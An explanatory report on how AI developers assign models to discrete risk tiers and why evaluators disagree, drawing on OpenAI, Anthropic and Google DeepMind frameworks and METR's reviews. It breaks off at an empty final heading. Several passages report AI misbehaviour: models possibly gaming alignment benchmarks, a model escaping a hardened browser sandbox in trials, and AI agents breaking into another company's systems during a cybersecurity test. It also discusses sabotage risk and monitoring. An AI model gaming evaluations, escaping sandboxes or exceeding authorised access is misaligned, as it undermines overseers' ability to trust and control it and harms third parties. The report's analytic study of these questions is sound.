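# Assigning AI systems to discrete risk tiers when evaluators disagree

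## What is a risk tier, and why do evaluators disagree about one?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and some of the governments that regulate them, sort the systems into a few ordered risk levels. Each level has consequences set in advance. A system at a low level may reach the public with ordinary precautions, while one at a high level may require tighter security, restricted access or a pause in development. Nobody can directly observe how much harm a system could do, so assigning a level depends on judgement. The developer's own staff, outside testers and officials often reach different answers, although the public usually sees one level per system.

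A *risk tier* is one of a small set of ordered hazard categories, each with safeguards or duties set in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at the University of Oxford, gives four example tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. A *threshold* is the stated condition that separates one tier from the next. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, February 2026), the safety document for a coding model, says that a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A *determination* is the formal decision that a given system is in a given tier. A company can make a determination while it still doubts that the system meets the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

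Risk tiers rank systems but don't measure how much worse one tier is than another. The step from tier 1 to tier 2 need not match the step from tier 3 to tier 4. Suppose, with invented figures, that typical systems in four tiers would cause 1, 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. Tier 4 would then be 100,000 times worse than tier 2. If one evaluator says tier 1 and another says tier 3, the tier numbers average to 2, but the corresponding death tolls average to about 500, fifty times the typical figure for tier 2. Most AI tiers have no such figures, even invented ones. Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. Developers have mostly used capability, meaning what a model can do in tests, because it is easier to measure, but the distance between two capability tiers has no unit.

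People accept this crudeness because tiers commit companies in advance. A company that decides how much danger is too much just before a launch, with competitors close behind, has a strong incentive to judge the danger tolerable. Tiers make it decide earlier and in public. They also speed up the response to a finding, because the company has already written down what it will do if a system crosses a line. Outsiders can also check compliance more easily against a category than against a long risk analysis. Compliance is now a legal matter in California, where a law known as SB 53 has required major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them since January 2026, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

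### Four sources of disagreement

Evaluators may disagree because they have seen different evidence, interpret the threshold differently, expect harm to come about in different ways, or want different amounts of caution. A single dispute often has several of these causes, but each needs its own remedy.

The most obvious source of disagreement is evidence, because evaluators have unequal access to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the Claude developer's assessment of the dangers of its own systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also had extensive non-public data.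 They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different dangers, so the difference in their findings can't be attributed to access. Still, an evaluator who has only the developer's report depends on what the developer chose to include.

Even with full access, evaluators can get test results that support different tiers. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and it solved none. An evaluator who knew only the first result would have good reason to assign a different tier from one who knew only the second.

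People who accept the same facts can still disagree about what a framework's wording means. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework calls for special safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Nolan reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous", and that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it did not look ambiguous to him. That dispute was about the duties attached to a tier, but the wording of thresholds can cause the same problem. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and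 two careful readers could disagree about how many systems that requires and how well defended a system must be to count as hardened.

Ecologists have names for these two kinds of doubt. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates *epistemic uncertainty*, which concerns facts that have a definite answer, from *linguistic uncertainty*, which concerns the language used to describe them. Epistemic uncertainty about a tier comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Linguistic uncertainty comes from vague wording, which leads people who accept the same facts to choose different tiers. The Codex dispute involved both. Besides the argument over the text, the Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the company conceded that it had only proxy tests for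 that autonomy.

Evaluators also disagree about how harm would come about. To choose its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI studied past incidents that did severe damage and found that each had required the discovery of advanced exploits, automation of an attack from start to finish, and consistency. It then picked a benchmark for each skill. An evaluator who expects AI-assisted attacks to resemble past ones will find those scores informative. One who expects most of the harm to come from many mediocre attacks on weak targets would want other tests and could put the same model in a different tier. Caputo and colleagues argue that tiers should reflect the abilities of malicious users and the state of defences as well as the model's own skills. This is sensible, but it gives evaluators more to disagree about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026)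 describes the existing methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly where a model's abilities depend on the tools and prompts around it.

The problem is worse for loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean that the model learned in training to game the benchmarks. Two evaluators can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same good score, depending on what they already believed about how such systems fail.

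The remaining source of disagreement is caution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold, and it regarded success on all three benchmarks as necessary for High but not sufficient. It assigned High anyway because it could not rule High out. An evaluator who shared all of OpenAI's beliefs about the model but wanted proof before restricting users would have left it a tier lower. The two would disagree about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

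### What more testing can settle

Testing helps most when evidence is missing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra, a model still in development. Its staff and outside experts kept testing. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development, but it might have seen those problems in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, on which Astra far outperformed the company's previous model. In expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. By 1 September, OpenAI had determined that the model meets the Critical threshold, as reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

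In other cases, the right tier remains unclear. When Anthropic revised its safety policy, it reported that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly and easily. These results rule out the simple argument for a low tier, but they do not prove that the models belong in a high one. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation is not developed enough to give decisive answers, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

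Evidence resolves disagreements about models of harm more slowly. Trials that measure how much a system helps real people with a dangerous task can expose a wrong assumption, as can records of actual attacks, but catastrophes are rare and nobody wants to wait for them to supply data. Tests cannot settle disagreements about a threshold's wording. Somebody has to rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic did in 2026 for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the new wording can change a system's tier even though the system has not changed. Tests also cannot determine how cautious an evaluator should be, but they can make differences in caution matter less. After Astra broke the hardened browser, an evaluator who demanded strong proof had much less room to disagree with one who did not.

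### What a single label leaves out

OpenAI's cybersecurity labels show how much detail a tier leaves out. In late 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable but below High, and expected models to cross that line soon. GPT-5.3-Codex then became the first model it treated as High. The two models scored 60% and 80%, respectively, on the simulated network attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and separately assessed model, also received High. The labels separate the first two models but not the second and third, and they don't show which model barely reached its tier or which was close to exceeding it. They also don't show how certain OpenAI was, since "High" included a model for which the company lacked definitive evidence.

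Publishing only the middle judgement hides a panel's disagreement in the same way. Suppose three evaluators each choose one of four tiers. The published label is tier 3 whether they all choose tier 3 or they choose tiers 2, 3 and 4. But in the second case, one of the three believes the system needs the strictest safeguards available, and an official deciding whether to prepare those safeguards would want to know that. Publishing a probability for each tier would preserve the difference.

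One reason to name a single tier for enforcement is that a duty must either apply or not apply. Another is that a company given a range of tiers may prefer to act on the lowest. The judgements behind the tier can still be published with it. If they are withheld, other companies and governments cannot tell a precautionary determination from a confident one. Anthropic found that its internal uncertainty weakened its case for action across the industry.

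### How many tiers, and who should set them

The Oxford meeting did not settle on a number of tiers. Caputo and colleagues argue that the number and the cut-offs should depend on how much risk society will tolerate and on the kind of risk. They prefer numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where these are possible, representative scenarios where they are not, and capability tests as a last resort. They want developers to classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. For borderline cases, they propose safety buffers, which are margins that keep a measurement error from putting a system in too low a tier. The margins would be wider at higher tiers. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a similar "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of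 tests.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part. The experts firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43), leaned against thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42), and favoured thresholds set by panels of several kinds of stakeholder (1.08). This fits the view at the Oxford meeting that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk to accept. The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Respondents also wanted thresholds to account for uncertainties (1.38).

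Respondents were much less sure about the number of tiers. They disagreed with a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), were indifferent to two tiers (0.02), and mildly supported more than two (0.50), with a quarter neutral on that last option. They agreed more clearly that different types of harm need different thresholds (1.22). No number of tiers removes the difficulty, because adding tiers gives evaluators more boundaries to disagree about, and having fewer makes each boundary more consequential.

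These scores deserve modest weight. Schuett and colleagues ran the survey in September and October 2024, long before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity, and they acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The questionnaire also contained linguistic uncertainty. Respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), but some may have taken the term to mean robust to technological change and others frequently updated.

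Neither the memo nor the survey gives a procedure for evaluators who disagree about the same system. Three older fields have had to develop one. Invasion biologists score the damage that alien species do on an ordered scale and record how confident they are in each score. Assessors for the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List place species in ordered categories of extinction risk, often with data that would fit more than one category. Seismic hazard analysts estimate how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given amount, and they include competing experts' models in the calculation instead of choosing one.

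## How do AI developers decide which tier a model belongs in?

AI developers have their own procedures, designed to place each model in a single tier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, describes one of these procedures from start to finish.

Anthropic started with thresholds written in words, two of which mattered for Opus 4.6. A model reaches the first, AI R&D-4, if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. The second, CBRN-4, concerns models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past either threshold would have needed more than the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards then in force.

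Staff then tested several versions of the model saved during training, including "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Different versions did best in different fields, so Anthropic counted scores from all of them as a precaution. The evidence included automated tests, attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

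Three Anthropic teams, Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel, summarised their findings in a report, and a fourth, Alignment Stress Testing, independently criticised it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. The two officers then determined that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold and released it under ASL-3.

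Evaluators who disagree can put their doubts into the report or the critique, but Anthropic does not describe giving them a vote or a veto. The company made some of the doubt public in the system card, where it repeated an earlier warning that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

### When models pass the easy tests

A *rule-out* is an argument that a system has not reached a threshold, usually because it fails easier proxy tests. Nobody can safely check whether a model would help a government to build a biological weapon, so testers choose tasks that any model with that ability should manage. A model that can't find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, for example, is unlikely to guide anyone through a whole weapons programme. Failing the proxy is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing doesn't show that the model has reached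 it, because the proxy may have been too easy.

A hypothetical example shows how the argument weakens. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that a model past it would pass the proxy test 98% of the time. When only 20% of models below the threshold can pass, a failure lowers the evaluator's probability to about 0.3% and a pass raises it to 35%. Once 90% of models below the threshold can pass, a pass raises the probability only from 10% to 11%, so the evaluator loses the reassurance of a failure but learns almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

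Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its lower safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. From October 2024, staff had to make a positive case that a model met this condition instead of relying on a fixed list of tests. If they could not, the stricter safeguards applied, just as they would have if someone had proved the model dangerous.

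By the time of Opus 4.6, the proxy tests for AI R&D-4 were of little further use, because the model had roughly reached the score limits Anthropic had set in advance for a straightforward rule-out. The company relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. A low score rules out a threshold only if testers have come close to the best a model can do. On one task, an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) more than doubled the performance Anthropic got with its standard one.

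Anthropic partly avoided the problem by promising to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. If a model did cross it, the company would have to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On the page where it records changes to its policy, Anthropic said it made the promise because ruling the threshold out had come to need assessments "more subjective than we would like". The promise didn't settle which tier Opus 4.6 belonged in, but it reduced the consequences of choosing the wrong one.

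### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first raised its safeguards on these grounds in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The company did not conclude that Opus 4 could do this. It said the model's knowledge of the subject had improved to the point where "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and called the decision precautionary and provisional.

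The decision burdened Anthropic's staff and some of its users. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tightened its security against theft of the model. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in a personal post that the work drew in people from across the company, many of whom had other priorities. The classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests, and staff had to handle the complaints and decide which customers to exempt.

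In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risk. They found that Anthropic had done more than the others, with ten evaluations of Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published evidence that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any.

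The most common tests were benchmarks with publicly described questions, and models already scored near the maximum on most of them. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was the most informative because it covers practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and models had surpassed that score. But Ho and Berg still hesitated to conclude that a model which answers such questions would help an amateur in the laboratory. They argued that a poor score on these benchmarks is reassuring but a good one is highly ambiguous.

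The tests that Anthropic designed itself are harder to assess. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times this baseline, or 125%, which is impossible to reach if scores stop at 100%. The company had not published the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but publishing the range of scores is unlikely to.

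Sceptics of the danger objected that making a pathogen takes hands-on skill learned in a laboratory, and that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. None of the tests fully answered these objections. Ho and Berg thought they had some force, though many people already have access to such laboratories. They concluded that the evidence did not strongly show that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in raising its safeguards because the evidence did not rule out the possibility.

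Those two conclusions are compatible because ASL-3 had come to mean "not shown to be safe". More than nine months after the decision, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though it had supported a large randomised trial. Laboratory trials also take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results arrive.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

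OpenAI sorts its models with two thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership.

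A model can be in a different tier in each field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The biological rating was precautionary, like the one for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the results with "indicative thresholds", most of them set at the 80th percentile of expert scores.

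| Test of laboratory knowledge | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's result on the third test depended on how refusals were scored. The model often refused to answer because OpenAI had trained it to decline dangerous requests. It falls well below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes to get an upper bound on what the model could do. This put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests, although the company suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated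 the model as High and added that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

OpenAI could still rule out the next tier up, Critical, in biology. It used four tests of the skills needed to design something new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, the model had to predict how well three newly found bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, and it scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI had several of the tests built on unpublished data so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. But OpenAI wrote that setting the thresholds was difficult for three of the four tests, and it settled on numbers after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A different panel might have chosen other thresholds, though Astra fell far short of most of the ones OpenAI used.

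For more than three weeks, OpenAI applied many of its precautions for Critical cybersecurity capability to Astra without having formally determined that the model belonged in that tier. When it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical, OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it was using tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, both because of its doubts about Astra and because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test.

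OpenAI said that month that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when OpenAI wrote it. The company still used the High and Critical tiers when it released Astra in September.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

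Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses an alert threshold as an early warning that a model is nearing one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company has reason to examine it more closely and prepare safeguards, but has not yet determined that the model has reached the level itself. Evaluators who disagree about whether a model has reached the level can therefore still agree that it is near. Anthropic and OpenAI could choose only between "reached" and "not reached", so they had to express the same doubt by treating a model as if it were in the higher tier.

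In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically apply them.

The value of an early warning depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Ho and Berg found in mid-2025 that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, compared with about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. They also judged Google DeepMind's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro less comprehensive than the other two companies' testing. Benchmarks are well suited to giving early warnings, but they are much less useful for deciding what to do next, when developers need to know whether the model would help an actual person cause serious harm.

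### Turning test scores into a level

All three developers rely on judgement to get from a set of scores to a tier. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, the security laboratory that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, has proposed a more mechanical method for the first step, turning scores into a capability level. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty as a curve, which normally starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

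With separate grades of difficulty, the rule can be written as

*L* = the highest *d* for which *s*(*d*) ≥ *c*,

where *s*(*d*) is the success rate at difficulty *d* and *c* is the chosen cut-off. Suppose, with invented results, that a model makes 25 attempts at each of five difficulties and succeeds 24, 18, 8, 3 and 0 times. The success rates are 96%, 72%, 32%, 12% and 0%. With a cut-off of 10%, the model is at level 4. If it had succeeded just once less at the fourth difficulty, its rate there would have been 8% and its level 3. With a cut-off of 50%, it would be at level 2.

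The right cut-off depends on the attacker. Someone who can try a hundred times unnoticed can use a model that works one time in ten, but someone who gets a single chance needs a more reliable one. Evaluators who disagree about the cut-off will assign different levels based on the same results, but the method requires them to state their disagreement as a number. Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one level loses information, but defends doing so because people often need one number to make a decision.

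Developers still have to translate capability levels into a risk tier. Irregular's second step is to list the combinations of skills that would let an attacker carry out a particular kind of harm, with a minimum level for each skill. A model poses the risk if it meets every minimum in at least one combination. For example, if the danger is an AI agent attacking a large company's network on its own, skill at writing deceptive emails does not matter by itself but matters a great deal if the model can also exploit software flaws and move from one machine to another. Irregular leaves the list of combinations to separate research tailored to each organisation, and evaluators who expect harm to happen in different ways can disagree again at this step.

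### Anthropic's turn to risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, partly because of its experience with unclear thresholds. The earlier policy linked each threshold to a set of safeguards and implied that the company would pause if it could not put them in place. The new policy keeps thresholds but attaches fewer fixed consequences to them, and it relies much more on regular reports on overall risk.

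Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the lower, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones. The third covers systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth covers systems that automate research. Anthropic promises at least ASL-3 protection at both weapons thresholds, applied to a wider range of uses at CB-2. For the other two, it mostly promises monitoring, public reporting and work towards stated goals. The policy now recommends stronger measures, such as security that could resist most states, for the whole industry.

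Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. For each danger, it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, discusses whether a model has crossed the threshold, and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. They receive the internal feedback along with the draft, and they must pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the report. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review, the reviewers must publicly state where they disagree with its main claims. People therefore have more ways to raise doubts than they had in the Opus 4.6 process.

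Besides the unclear thresholds, Anthropic's reason was that one company's safeguards do little good if competitors release equally capable models without them. Karnofsky's further reason was that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, at great cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, which bears on how far anyone should trust such a finding. He did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the incentive.

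The research threshold has been hard to put into words. Version 3.0 dropped AI R&D-4 and kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified the rate of progress. If models normally gain a factor of 9 in a year from extra computing power and better algorithms combined, a doubled rate would mean a factor of about 81. In July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady because other sources of progress had slowed. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The difficult question about Opus 4.6 was never answered, and it no longer applies because the boundary it concerned was removed.

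Critics objected most to the loss of the implied promise to pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an exception for cases where competitors were less careful. They were fairly positive overall, because they preferred honesty about a commitment to one that Anthropic would not keep, and because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

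A remaining worry is that Anthropic still grades its own work, which the new policy has not resolved. Outside review is compulsory only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that an independent researcher would need. The trust can also request a review at other times. Otherwise, whether outsiders get to examine the company's doubts depends first on Anthropic's own yes-or-no decision about the threshold it has found hardest to define.

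## What happened when evaluators disagreed about particular models?

Outside reviewers have closely examined two of Anthropic's harder decisions: whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior researcher, and whether the company's later Mythos models could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In both cases, the reviewers accepted Anthropic's tier but had much less confidence than Anthropic in the evidence for it.

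### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's whole job. A score below 0.6 on a suite of tasks based partly on Anthropic staff's past projects would have ruled out that ability, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On a test of making low-level code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, when 300-fold corresponded to 40 hours of an expert's work. Yet it narrowly failed an easier test, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems when it needed more than 22.5 to pass. That test was for a lower threshold, whose safeguards were already in force.

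Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff. It asked 16 technical employees whether there was more than a 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users. This time, the company included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users may work in areas that are unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less also know less about what it can do.

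Eleven of the 16 respondents thought a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it was likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job, so nearly a third gave a positive answer. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would prevent a rule-out. It said only that it would expect a model past the threshold to get many of them from across the company.

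Several of those five had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with their first, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16 in the system card and again in its February 2026 Risk Report.

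Part of this disagreement was about wording. The comments Anthropic published fairly consistently describe a model with plenty of raw ability but poor taste, which lost track of large codebases and was slow to change its plans. Several respondents thought it was powerful enough for entry-level work, and it sometimes finished a week's task in less than a day with some hand-holding. Whether that makes it a "drop-in replacement" depends on how much hand-holding a replacement may need. Clarifying the question was sensible, but Anthropic followed up only with the five respondents whose answers implied more risk, and the eleven who answered "unlikely" could have misread the question too.

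Anthropic expressed more doubt in the system card than in the Risk Report. In the card, it called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed itself in a "gray zone". In the summary of the Risk Report, it described Opus 4.6 as "far from" fully automating research in key fields and rated the risk of catastrophe "very low". The two statements are compatible because automating a whole field is much harder than replacing a junior researcher. The body of the Risk Report says that ruling out the lower standard had become less straightforward, but it does not mention that five people had first answered the other way.

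### METR's two reviews

METR examined this argument in March and April 2026 and published two versions of its review in May. The original, which METR recommended to readers, covered the Risk Report as it then stood. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

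METR's updated review leaves out two faults that the original version had found in Anthropic's Risk Report, because METR expected Anthropic to fix the text. The first concerned one of the five employees, who, METR learned in correspondence with Anthropic, had never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. The second, smaller fault was that Anthropic had asked its staff about "modest" improvements to scaffolding but left out that word in the Risk Report, which slightly overstated the result.

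Correcting the count does little to fix the survey's larger problem, its coarse answer options. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance, although only the 1% estimates would be reassuring. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all of them had answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of the staff could have believed the opposite, at the 95% confidence level.

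METR also worried that the survey's wording nudged people towards lower answers. Anthropic put ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, in the title and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input in ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees might feel more pressure to be reassuring in a direct conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

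Even a neutral survey would have depended on how well people can judge AI's effect on their work, and METR's randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of such judgements. The 16 employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between their jobs, but Anthropic published nothing that would distinguish them from bad guesses.

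METR also had two objections to the reasoning. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for the automation of other dangerous fields, because it understands AI research best. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI systems with human experts in each field. Second, Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate research. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers. METR was therefore uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

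METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence beyond the original Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on its use inside the company, which helped but was not enough. METR would "likely disagree" with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It rated none of the faults critical, meaning severe enough to overturn the conclusion, but it probably would have rated some of them critical if it had had neither the outside evidence nor the additional evidence from Anthropic.

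This only weakly supports a release decision, because much of it arrived after the release. Months of uneventful public use can confirm that a low tier was right, but a developer cannot have that evidence when it first assigns the tier.

For future surveys, METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted to survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and describe how long each respondent had used the model and with what access. Outside the survey, it suggested tracking figures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency or spending on AI research.

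Anthropic used a different argument in June, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5, a later and more capable model. It relied partly on its staff's extensive use of the model, with documented examples of mistakes a competent researcher would not make. It also checked that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which addresses METR's objection about acceleration short of full automation. METR also tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported that METR's conclusions were consistent with its own.

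METR's independence had limits in the February review. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the arrangement was a pilot, veto publication. Anthropic used neither power, and METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

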